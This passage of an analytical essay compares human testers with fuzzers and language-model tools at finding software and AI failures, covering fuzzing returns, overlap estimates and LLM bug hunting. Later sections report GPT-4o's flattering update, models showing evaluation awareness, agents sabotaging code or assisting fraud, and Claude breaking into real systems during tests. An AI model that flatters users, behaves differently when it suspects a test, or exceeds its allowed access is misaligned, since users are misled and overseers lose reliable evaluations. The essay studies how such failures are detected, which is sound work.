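There is much less evidence about a difference in kind. Li and colleagues found that people and automated attacks had most success against different defences, which hints at such a difference, but only in ways of getting past a defence. The organisers of all four studies decided in advance what harm the attacker should cause, so we cannot tell from these comparisons whether people are better at noticing harms that nobody has yet thought to test for.

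## Whether more searching would close the gap

Automated tools may miss some failures only because they have not searched long enough. If so, a company could close the gap between people and tools by buying more computing time. How much it would need depends on how likely a single try is to find the failure and whether further tries cover anything new.

### How long a rare failure takes

If each independent try finds a failure with probability *p*, the average wait is 1/*p* tries. A fuzzer that runs a million inputs a second finds a failure with *p* = 10⁻⁹ in about 17 minutes on average. With *p* = 10⁻¹⁸, it takes about 32,000 years. The fuzzer can find both failures, so they differ in degree. But no test of a reasonable length could distinguish the second failure from one the fuzzer could never find.

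Extra machines help only up to a point. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, mention that Google had more than 25,000 machines fuzzing its own software and open-source projects. If each ran a million inputs a second, together they would take about 15 months on average to find the second failure, and more than 1,200 years to find one a thousand times rarer. A million inputs a second is also fast. At 1,000 a second, one machine would need nearly 12 days to find even the first failure.

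The value of *p* depends on the tool as well as the failure. Suppose a bug appears only when eight bytes of the input have one exact value. Random bytes match that value about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tries. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, and the fuzzer keeps any input that passes one more check, each byte takes about 256 tries. All eight then take about 2,000 tries, plus the tries spent changing the wrong byte.

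Most modern fuzzers get this sort of feedback from code coverage, a record of which parts of the program have run. But Ganguly and Menzies (2025) note in *From Coverage to Causes* that coverage-guided fuzzers often ignore inputs that trigger a vulnerability without reaching new code.

The harness, which passes inputs to the program, can also reduce *p* to zero. Google (2024) described a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that had probably existed for two decades. A harness written by a language model exposed it, and Google thought that the existing human-written harnesses could not have. If so, running those harnesses on more machines would not have helped. In another project, cJSON, an AI-written harness exposed a new vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written harness. Even tests that run every line of a function can miss bugs, because the same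 lines can behave differently under different settings.

### Why each further bug costs more

Böhme and Falk measured how quickly the returns from fuzzing diminish by running two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that each doubling of the number of machines added about as many new bugs as the last, or fewer. To find one more bug in the same 24 hours, a company might have to double its machines, then double them again to find another.

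Suppose one bug appears once in 1,000 inputs, a second once in 2,000, a third once in 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the inputs makes about one more bug likely to appear, and the twentieth bug needs more than 500 million inputs. When Böhme and Falk simulated a program with a few common bugs and very many rare ones, the simulated curves looked much like the measured ones. The rule would not hold if every bug were equally hard to find, because a modest increase in machines would then expose most of them.

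Finding the same bugs again is much easier, since twice as many machines can find all the known ones in half the time. If a person reports a bug and an engineer then shows that a fuzzer can reach it, *p* is above zero for that bug. That result is little help in estimating how much fuzzing it would take to find the next unreported bug.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by recording ordinary fuzzing runs and dividing the times by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines share every useful input immediately. The halving of the time follows directly from this assumption. In a small trial with real parallel runs, 32 fuzzers that did not share their inputs gained little more than 32 fuzzers that ignored coverage, so finding new bugs probably takes more computing power than the simulation suggests. The direct evidence about vulnerabilities also comes from only 25 programs,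 and the rest of the data cover crashes and code coverage.

The pattern also had exceptions. On the network analyser Wireshark, the equivalent of 64 machines covered no more code than eight did. On libxml2, a library for reading XML files, coverage began to grow faster again during a three-month run. A long stretch without new finds is therefore weak evidence that nothing is left to find.

The same mathematics can make a difference in degree look like a difference in kind. In a search of *n* inputs, a bug that appears once in *n*/10 inputs has a better than 99.99% chance of turning up, while one that appears once in 100*n* inputs has a chance of about 1%. Two searches of this length will therefore probably both find most of the common bugs and both miss most of the rare ones. An engineer could easily conclude that the fuzzer cannot find the rare bugs at all.

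Several security researchers told Böhme and Falk that building a better fuzzer was a more promising way to find new bugs than adding machines. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that how hard a bug is to find is not fixed, and that better ways of changing inputs and better feedback can reduce the work needed to find it by orders of magnitude. matklad, who also favours improving the fuzzer, accepts that no test is ever thorough enough and that more bugs will turn up elsewhere.

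### When more computing found nothing

Team Atlanta compared adding computing power with changing the method. It collected 54 vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects and ran Jazzer, a leading Java fuzzer, on all of them. Jazzer triggered eight of the vulnerabilities with three processor cores and 12 hours for each target. It triggered eight again with 50 cores and 24 hours, about 33 times as much processor time.

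In 46% of cases, Jazzer never reached the vulnerable code. In another 39%, it reached the code but could not produce an input that triggered the vulnerability. Some vulnerabilities, for instance, needed an archive file with the right internal structure. On half of the targets, coverage reached 95% of its final level within 15 minutes, so Jazzer reached little new code in the remaining time.

The team then added language-model agents that read the source code and wrote inputs tailored to it. The best version of this combined system, called Gondar, triggered 41 of the 54 vulnerabilities. A version that used the open-weight model GLM-5 triggered 35 and cost $392 in total, while the large Jazzer run had cost $3,264.

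Team Atlanta calls the fuzzer's problem "a semantic gap, not a resource gap". *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, the 2026 paper on the same experiments, similarly concludes that scaling resources does not solve the fuzzer's fundamental limitations. This is fair practical advice, but it does not make the difference one of kind. The agents and the fuzzer found seven vulnerabilities only by working together. For one of them, in the Apache ZooKeeper software, an agent wrote an archive that was nearly right and Jazzer altered it until it triggered the failure. Jazzer could produce the final input and recognise the failure, but it was very unlikely to reach that input from its own starting inputs. The hints that Lin and colleagues gave the ARTEMIS agent similarly let it start much closer to the vulnerability.

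Team Atlanta built both Gondar and the benchmark, which gives Gondar an advantage in the comparison. Nineteen of the vulnerabilities were already public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them. Neither point affects the finding that the fuzzer gained nothing from the extra processor time.

More searching can help a language model if it makes the model read code that it would otherwise have skipped. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test on an unpublished vulnerability. Strix, an autonomous agent, ran for almost 12 hours, used 60 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and missed it. A model running on local hardware found it every time, using a simple program that went through the project file by file and consumed 120 million tokens. Almost every model recognised the vulnerability once the review reached the right file. This single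 case suggests that models sometimes miss vulnerabilities they could recognise because they don't open the right file.

People and fuzzers can both miss the same bugs for a long time. In OpenSSL, an AI system found a dozen vulnerabilities in code that engineers had fuzzed for millions of processor-hours and expert teams had audited for over two decades, according to the system's developers, quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026). One of the bugs came from an earlier library dating from the 1990s.

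### Estimating what is left from overlap

We can use the number of failures that two methods both find to estimate how many neither has found. Ecologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

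With failures, the first method's reports play the part of the marked fish. If method A finds *A* failures, method B finds *B*, and both find *s* of the same ones, then

total ≈ *A* × *B* / *s*

For the earlier example of 30 and 40 failures with ten in common, the estimate is 120, so about 60 remain.

Software researchers have used this method on code inspections since the 1990s. It is now spreading to records of AI agents' actions, and *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) lists six conditions for applying it to incomplete logs.

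The formula assumes that a failure which one method finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Real failures rarely fit this assumption, because some are easy for everybody. Suppose a system has 100 easy failures and 100 hard ones, and that the two methods search independently:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures present | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by the tool | 50 | 5 | 55 |
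| Found by people | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Found by both (on average) | 10 | 0.1 | about 10 |

The estimated total is 55 × 22 / 10, or 121 failures. People and the tool have found 67, so a safety team would think that 54 remain. The true total is 133, so 66 remain. Almost all the shared failures are easy ones, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

Estimating the two groups separately would give the correct total for the easy failures (50 × 20 / 10 = 100). It would not help with the hard ones, because the two methods will usually have found none in common, and the formula would then require dividing by zero. The team would also have to know which failures were hard for both methods, including those that neither had found. No version of the estimate includes failures that neither method could ever report, because they do not affect the overlap.

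### Methods with different weaknesses

The opposite error occurs when two methods are good at finding different failures. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out how the strengths and weaknesses of two methods combine. For each fault, they define a method's miss rate as the chance that one application of the method fails to find it. They assume that, for any particular fault, whether one method succeeds has no effect on the other. Averaged over all faults,

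chance that both miss = (average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance measures how the two miss rates vary together from fault to fault. It is positive when the same faults tend to be hard for both methods to find, and negative when faults that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose method A has a 0.1 chance of missing each fault in one half of the set and a 0.9 chance of missing each fault in the other half, and method B has the reverse pattern. Each method misses half of the faults on average. Multiplying those averages gives a 0.25 chance that both methods miss a fault, but the actual chance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for every fault. The difference, −0.16, is the covariance between the two methods' miss rates.

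Running A twice is far less useful than running A and B once each. Both runs of A miss a fault from its strong half with probability 0.01 and one from its weak half with probability 0.81, an average of 0.41. A would need 17 runs to do better than one run each of A and B. If A missed faults in its weak half every time, instead of nine times in ten, no number of runs would bring its average probability of a miss below 0.5, and A and B would differ in kind on those faults.

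The overlap formula gives a very misleading answer for this example. If the program has 200 faults, each method finds 100 on average and they share 18. The formula estimates a total of about 556, which suggests that more than 370 faults remain when only 18 do. A small overlap can therefore mean either that many faults remain or that the two methods complement each other so well that few do, and the overlap alone cannot show which. On OpenMRS, where people and tools shared only ten vulnerabilities, the formula would give a total of about 16,700, but most of that is probably an effect of comparing tests on the running application with analysis of its source code.

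Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had trained computer science students either to read code or to run functional tests, and given them two simulated programs with eight planted faults each. The results covered 27 code readers and 36 testers. One fault was missed by 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, while another was missed by 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers.

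From these rates, the researchers calculated what share of the faults different pairs would miss:

| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if the covariance were zero | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A mixed pair of one reader and one tester did best on both programs, even though readers and testers tended slightly to struggle with the same faults on the first. On the second, they tended to struggle with different faults, so a mixed pair would miss fewer than their separate results suggest. Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two readers would miss as much as two testers, a mixed pair will miss less than either pair, unless the two methods have identical miss rates on every fault.

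Students carried out both methods, so changing the method was enough to produce this benefit without a machine. This supports the view that every method has its own blind spots. But the experiment could show only differences in degree, because the psychologists had chosen faults that either method could detect. Nobody actually worked in pairs. Each program had eight faults, so a different choice of faults could have changed the covariance considerably.

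The same reasoning explains why running one language model many times may add less than independent tries would. If the first run misses a failure, that failure is more likely to be hard for the model to find, so a second run is more likely to miss it too. Varying the model, the method or the person, as Sprague proposes, therefore helps most if the replacement has difficulty finding different failures.

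### Two machines on one JavaScript engine

For Project Zero, Groß counted the bugs that the fuzzer Fuzzilli and the model-driven BigSleep each reported in Chrome's V8 engine between April and September 2026. The comparison shows how much two automated tools can differ on the same software. Fuzzilli usually starts on new code within a few hours, so it can report a bug before BigSleep's daily run.

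| What is counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities with a fix, minus known duplicates | 37 | 45 |

Whether BigSleep or Fuzzilli is ahead changes twice as the counting rule becomes stricter. Many of BigSleep's reports had little bearing on security, and many of Fuzzilli's were duplicates or gave the developers nothing to act on. Groß considers the final result roughly a tie.

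In the bug tracker, the overlap between the two tools' specific bugs was 25%. Groß thinks this method tends to underestimate overlap, so Project Zero also ran experiments on vulnerabilities that had come to light since 2023 to estimate the theoretical overlap, meaning the overlap in what each tool could find. The estimate was roughly 60%.

Part of the difference probably comes from how bugs are reported and closed. Clusterfuzz, the system that files the reports, identifies duplicates by comparing details of the crash. Two inputs can trigger the same bug but crash in slightly different ways, so Clusterfuzz files two reports. When a developer fixes the bug from one report, the other input no longer causes a crash, and Clusterfuzz closes its report without a fix attached. Groß found a Fuzzilli report from May that was opened and closed this way within a day. The final count leaves out such reports,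 so a bug that both tools found can be credited to only one. A quick fix can also remove a bug before the second tool finds it.

The experiments avoid this race, but they may err in the other direction. If the training data for BigSleep's language model included descriptions of some of the older vulnerabilities, it would have found them more easily than new ones. The true overlap for new code could therefore lie between the two figures.

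How the overlap is measured greatly affects the estimate of how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. If 25% is the share of all distinct vulnerabilities, the two tools found about 66, including 16 in common, and the capture-recapture formula gives a total of around 100. If the overlap in the same six months had been 60%, they would have found about 51 distinct vulnerabilities, with 31 in common, and the formula would give 54. The change in measurement alone reduces the estimated number still undiscovered from about 36 to three.

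Neither percentage is surprisingly low. If two copies of one tool each had an independent 40% chance of finding any given bug, both would find 25% of the bugs that at least one of them found. With a 75% chance, the overlap would be 60%. The tracker figure could arise without any difference between the tools. The experiments are better evidence of a real difference because they tested what each tool could find. Groß concludes that only fuzzing or only a language model could discover a substantial portion of the vulnerabilities.

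The tools differ most clearly in whether they find configuration and integration bugs. BigSleep initially reported many of these, including a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings that did not yet work properly. Fuzzilli generates JavaScript programs, so it has no obvious way to detect that a setting should have been blocked. Groß excluded most of these bugs from the main comparison because they had little effect on security, so the tools differ more in the types of bug they report than is apparent from the 45 and the 37.

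In a 2023 talk on Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith listed concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, among the types that remain hard to find by fuzzing. An input may trigger such a bug on one run and not on the next, so a fuzzer can generate the right input and still miss the bug. Fuzzing has an advantage over reading the code when a bug comes from an odd combination of features that looks harmless, because a fuzzer can try combinations that a reader would have no reason to suspect.

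BigSleep's improvement suggests that better models matter at least as much as longer searches. Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* quotes BigSleep's developers, who wrote in 2024 that a fuzzer built for a particular target would probably be at least as effective as their system. Two years later, BigSleep slightly outperformed Fuzzilli, which is such a fuzzer. Project Zero has not tuned either system for cost per bug and does not compare their costs, so it is unclear which was cheaper.

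An overlap of 25% to 60% between two machines is a useful baseline for studies of people. If a person and a tool overlap by a similar amount on the same code, that is not evidence that the person has a special ability. An overlap well below that range would be more interesting, but researchers would first have to rule out differences in access, time and how they counted duplicates.

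## Recognising a failure that nobody has specified

A longer search helps only if the tool can detect the failures it causes. Many tools lack an oracle for failures that break an unwritten rule, and this is the second main explanation of the gap between people and automated testing.

### Crashes and broken invariants

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) divides the rules that software should keep into universal properties, which apply to every program, and arbitrary properties, which are specific to one. For example, no program should read memory it has already released, so a toolmaker can write one check for this and use it everywhere. Hellerstein's example of an arbitrary property is that "every voter can only vote once". This is right for an election but wrong for a television contest that lets viewers vote every night. A tool can't determine from two votes by one person whether anything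 has gone wrong, just as the fuzzer in the online shop could not identify the second discount as a mistake.

Lecture notes from the New Jersey Institute of Technology call a check such as a crash detector an implicit oracle. According to the notes, such a check can use only facts that are true of all programs, and most bugs in most programs do not cause crashes.

A wrong answer can look ordinary. In the bug that matklad's fuzzer tracked down, the library searched the text "zabb" and returned "b" when it should have returned the whole text. Many correct searches return "b", so a tool needs the right answer to compare with the result. The tool may also need information that the system normally hides. When matklad's team at the database company TigerBeetle prepared for tests by an outside project called Jepsen, they exposed the database's internal timestamps to make bugs easier to find.

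Some tools can infer rules without being told them. Long before language models could read programs, Engler, Chen and colleagues described a method in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* that infers what the programmer must have believed and looks for contradictions. If one line of code uses a pointer to fetch data, the programmer presumably believed that the pointer was valid. If the next line checks whether the pointer is empty, the programmer presumably believed that it might be, and one of those beliefs is wrong. The method only finds errors that make the code inconsistent, so it would miss the error in a shop that consistently lets customers reuse every discount code as often as they like.

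A language model can also draw on documentation and what it has learned about similar software. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, infers properties the functions should have, and writes and runs tests for them. According to Anthropic, the agent found hundreds of potential bugs in popular packages such as NumPy and Pandas. The developers may never have intended a property that the agent infers, so the researchers reviewed its bug reports through a more laborious process than they would use for their own code.

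### Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares how well four methods find logic bugs with and without being given the rule that each bug breaks. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers chose 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in image-png, which handles PNG images, three in the compression tool zstd and one in Brotli, another compression tool.

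The model received the source code from before the repair. In the blind trials, it had to infer the invariant from the code, while in the informed trials the researchers also told it the invariant. They ran each method three times on each bug, and the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run.

After each run, a grader tried the inputs on the unrepaired and repaired versions of the program. If an input gave different results, the researchers counted the bug as rediscovered. The repaired program was therefore the oracle, which isn't available for a bug that is still unknown.

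All four methods used Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and looks for flaws. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that the program is correct, and a step it can't justify points to a possible bug. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that even a machine-checked proof covers only its own specification. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down each path. The fourth method was fuzzing with the model's help.

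| Method | Bugs found without the invariant | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

Telling the model the rule closed much of the gap. Informal proofs then found 13 more bugs, and code review found nine more. Informal proofs found all 21 bugs, so the model could evidently produce an input that triggered each one.

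However, knowing the rule does more than help the model recognise a failure. For example, a model told that an image must keep its dimensions when the program decodes it also learns which part of the code to read and what sort of image to try. The detailed hints that Lin and colleagues gave the ARTEMIS agent helped it in a similar way. Anthropic's test can't separate these effects, so the rise from eight to 21 is an upper limit on the improvement from recognition alone.

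Even with the invariant, fuzzing found only one bug, which suggests that fuzzers lack more than an oracle. Someone still had to turn the invariant into a check that a program could run, and the fuzzer had to reach an input that broke it. Symbolic execution had a similar problem, because the engine could confirm only two of the 13 bugs that the model found by reading the code.

### What the scores leave out

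The blind scores probably understate what the model could recognise, because the researchers gave no credit for finding a different bug. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the runs also found 316 other bugs. Of these, 189 were already fixed or known, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A model that spent its time on one of them would have scored zero in the blind trial. In the informed trial, the researchers had told the model which rule to concentrate on, so part of the difference between the two scores may come from knowing which bug they wanted.

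The researchers also assumed that a model that produced a successful input had reasoned correctly about the invariant. With up to 1,000 inputs per run, a model could sometimes succeed by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the results, because model-assisted fuzzing should have been about as likely to produce a lucky input, and it found nothing in the blind trials. But the grader did not check the model's explanation, so some successes may have come from mistaken reasoning.

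Three runs are also too few to show that a method can't find a bug. A method with a 20% chance of success in each run would miss the bug in all three about half the time, since 0.8³ is 0.51.

The choice of software matters too, because all 21 bugs came from general-purpose programs whose purpose is public. It is fairly clear what a compression tool should do, for example, because anyone who compresses a file and then decompresses it expects to get the same file back. But a particular company's refund rules may be known only to a manager, and a model that infers the first kind of rule may not be able to infer the second. Anthropic's benchmark also didn't include people working under the same conditions, so it doesn't show how many of the rules a person would have inferred from the code.

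### Newer models and remembered bugs

The researchers also tried blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2, released little more than a year after Sonnet 4.5, found 15. The task and the number of runs stayed the same, so the improvement came from the models. The newer ones seem to be better at working out rules that nobody has told them.

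Another possibility is that the newer models' training data covered more of the bugs. All 21 were public, and newer models usually have more recent training data. To check, Anthropic asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. This was sensible, but a model that can't describe a bug when asked might still reproduce the repair from its training data when shown the surrounding code. A stronger check would be to use bugs that became public only after the models' training ended.

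The team also found previously undisclosed bugs, which the models could not have memorised. They were in macOS, the Rust compiler, the chip security project Caliptra and the part of Linux that checks small programs, called eBPF programs, before they run. Faisal says there were more than 100 in the eBPF checker. The researchers sometimes supplied a broad rule in these cases. For Rust, they asked Claude to prove that code written in the language's safe subset never touches invalid memory, which is Rust's central promise.

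Claude wrote a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it, exposing a bug that had been in the compiler for more than seven years. An existing tool called Miri reports an error when it runs this program, so the rule was well known and an oracle was available, but nobody had written a program that triggered the bug. People may therefore attribute a missed bug to a failure of recognition when the harder step was producing the input.

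These results suggest that the difference between people and automation on logic bugs depends heavily on the tool. For a fuzzer that only detects crashes, the difference is one of kind. A language model that reads the code can infer some of the rules, and for those bugs the difference looks more like one of degree. Mythos 5.2 still missed six of the 21 bugs in the blind trials. It isn't clear whether it would find them with more runs or would need to be given the rules.

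### Starting from past bugs

A model can also use a past bug to decide what to look for. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, gave an agent old bug reports from Chrome's V8 engine. The agent works out which assumption failed in the old bug, looks for other code that relies on a similar assumption, and writes a test program for each suspected bug. It looks for crashes, failed internal checks, and results that violate the JavaScript specification. Another agent then repeats the test, and a person decides whether to report the result.

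In about a month, the agent worked through roughly 750 of 3,146 old reports and found 40 bugs, three of which other people or tools had already reported. V8's developers had fixed 28 of the 40 by the time Park and Yun wrote, and Google paid $35,000 in bounties for four of them. The agent also searched two other JavaScript engines, starting from 100 V8 reports for each, and found five bugs in Firefox's SpiderMonkey and 14 in Apple's JavaScriptCore. One of these 19 was a duplicate.

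In one case, the old bug involved a count that could outgrow the 16 bits V8 had set aside for it. The agent found the same mistake in a different compiler within V8. JavaScript with a huge number of local variables triggered the old bug, while a WebAssembly program with 66,000 branches to the same place triggered the new one. A fuzzer that made small changes to the old test program would have been very unlikely to produce the new one.

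V8's developers had already written a check for this mistake, but only test builds of the engine include it. Several other bugs on Park and Yun's list also set off such internal checks, and at least four violate the published JavaScript specification, so these rules already existed in writing. As with the Rust bug, part of the agent's advantage was working out how to break a known rule. For comparison, Park and Yun ran the fuzzer Fuzzilli for 72 hours. It found no bugs, but it covered less than 18% of the code and Google runs it for far longer, so this comparison is weak evidence of what fuzzing can find. V8's own fuzzers had found one of the three duplicates a day before Park and Yun reported it.

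To measure how much the old reports helped, Park and Yun ran the agent without them or the stage that analyses them. With about $1,000 to spend at each of three effort levels, it found two bugs in total, compared with nine when it had the reports. These numbers are small and come from single runs, but they suggest that a model can find some bugs without an example of what can go wrong and does better when it starts from one.

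The reports are also partly a human contribution, since people investigated and explained many of the old bugs. But the old 16-bit bug was found by BigSleep, Google's model-driven system, so in that case the idea used by one automated tool came from another.

Park and Yun also measured how consistent the agent was. They ran it five times on the starting report for each of 21 bugs that their experiments had found (unrelated to Anthropic's 21). The best version of the agent rediscovered 15 of the bugs at least once, but it succeeded in only 32 of the 105 runs. An agent that misses a bug on its first attempt may well find it on a later one.

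### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Correct behaviour is harder to specify for a chatbot than for ordinary software, because reasonable people may disagree about whether a reply is supportive or harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because of its sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

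OpenAI's automated evaluations of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to release the update.

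According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong decision and that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measures.

This is good evidence that people can sense a failure before anyone has built a test for it, but weaker evidence that only people can. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But OpenAI had no test that applied this rule to the new model. A language model given the Model Spec could presumably have scored replies for sycophancy.

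The users in the A/B tests also missed the problem and approved of the update. OpenAI thinks training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse. A user who receives a flattering reply may enjoy it and see no failure. The harm is easier to see across many conversations, or in one with somebody in distress.

It is also hard to know how much weight to give a tester's unease. People remember the GPT-4o testers because they turned out to be right. If testers often feel that a new model is slightly off and most of those releases cause no trouble, a developer that acted on every such feeling would delay many harmless updates. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel this way or how often they turn out to be right.

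OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and its own monitoring had shown that something was wrong. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even rare kinds of conversation would have happened many times.

OpenAI then began adding measurements of sycophancy to its pre-release checks, in line with matklad's advice to improve the test when it misses a bug. It also said it would block a release over personality or reliability problems, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. Automated tests can measure sycophancy in every later model, but only because people first noticed and named the problem.

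### Harms that nobody has listed

CSET also argued for human judgement after DEF CON 2024. It found automation useful when a red-teaming exercise has a clear scope, but said a tool for running prompts can't help users decide which failures to test for. What counts as a harm is often subjective and uncertain, so CSET expects organisations to keep needing experts in the areas where people will use a model. Microsoft's red team reached much the same conclusion from its own operations. In one of them, testers found gender bias by counting the people in sets of generated images.

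People can be limited by a list too. CSET notes that there is no standard definition of a flaw in a language model, which is why the organisers of the 2024 event used the model card. If a participant had found a harm that the card did not address, the judges might well have rejected the report. The advantage CSET and Microsoft describe depends on letting people go beyond the list, which many human tests don't allow.

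Both organisations were writing about the tools of 2024, before models could infer as many software rules as they can now. It is uncertain how far that progress applies to social harms. A model looking for a logic bug has the code and often documentation, but the evidence of a social harm may be in how people have started to use a product. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Neither a person nor a model could have learned this from the Model Spec. An automated tool that could read recent conversations might have detected the change, although reading them raises privacy problems.

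Deciding what counts as a failure can also require a choice between values. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four alignment failures in models acting as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling material and coaching whistleblowers. Most people would call sabotaging code and assisting fraud failures. But an employee who wanted to expose wrongdoing might be grateful for coaching, while the company that deployed the agent might object, and more computation will not settle which of them is right.

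### Automated auditing agents

Developers now use language models to audit other models. An auditing agent can hold long, varied conversations with a model and read far more of the results than people could. How the agent records what it sees partly determines whether it can report a behaviour nobody asked about.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes part of the audit that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.2. One model, with tools for inspecting Mythos's internal workings, reviews each transcript. A second model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of several named behaviours, and Anthropic reports the share that score 6 or more. One of these behaviours is evaluation awareness, which means that the model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a choice that matters. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts,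 up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

Scores like these measure how common a behaviour is once someone has defined it. They can't reveal an unlisted behaviour, because it has no score. Notes from the model that reviews the transcripts might include something unexpected, but somebody has to read them and decide that it matters.

cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an audit may never see the failure. A perfect judge would be no help then, because the transcripts would contain nothing to recognise. The failure would appear only in real use, where people often see it first.

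A search for a well-defined failure can also go wrong. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. There were about 141,000 relevant transcripts, so it relied on an AI agent to search them. It disclosed three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

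The search failed at the step of choosing where to look. The relevant transcripts were missing from what the agent examined; it had not mistaken a break-in for acceptable behaviour. Only automation could expand the search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, but a chance discovery during other work prompted the expansion.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after these incidents. This suggests that Anthropic learned something from the incidents that it had not learned from its planned evaluations, although the incidents took place during tests of a different ability.

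The evidence so far therefore doesn't show that auditing agents can reliably find behaviours nobody has listed. One way to test this is to train a model to have a hidden flaw and give the auditor no description of it. The flaw would have to be unlike those in the auditor's instructions and training data, or the auditor might find it by working through a list of familiar ones.

### When the automated judge is wrong

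An automated judge can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. False alarms are easier to study, because people can check what the judge flags. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. However, the 1,900 were probably not a random sample. If Anthropic sent the most convincing reports first, the rate among the other 21,119 could be much lower.

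A review of flagged cases also can't show how many failures the judge missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a failure, and an automated judge catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 179 transcripts, and a person who reads them all will learn that 80 are real failures. The other 20 failures are among the 9,821 transcripts that the judge passed. A person reading those at random would have to read nearly 500, on average, to find one failure.

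This problem gets worse as failures get rarer. If only ten transcripts contained a failure and the judge missed two, the reader would have to go through thousands to find one of them. Developers are therefore least likely to know how well their judge works on the rarest failures.

Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, faced this problem with Alive2, a program that checks whether a compiler has changed the meaning of code while making it faster. They could find false alarms by examining each error it reported. Missed alarms were much harder to find because the compiler they were checking rarely made mistakes, so they had few wrong results to test Alive2 on.

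One of their solutions was to create wrong results on purpose. They generated a random function, altered it slightly, and ran both versions. If the two gave different answers, Alive2 should report that one cannot replace the other. Any such pair that it accepted would reveal an error it had failed to detect.

Developers can test a judge of AI behaviour in the same way, by writing transcripts that contain a known failure and counting how many the judge wrongly passes. But this measures the judge's error rate only for failures the developers thought of. A judge could catch every planted example of flattery, fraud and sabotage and still miss a harm that its developers had not imagined.

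## Whether failures carry over to other systems

A failure matters more if it also affects systems that nobody has tested for it. Bug patterns can carry over between programs, as they did between JavaScript engines. An attack on one language model may even work word for word on another, so researchers can measure transfer by trying the same text on other models.

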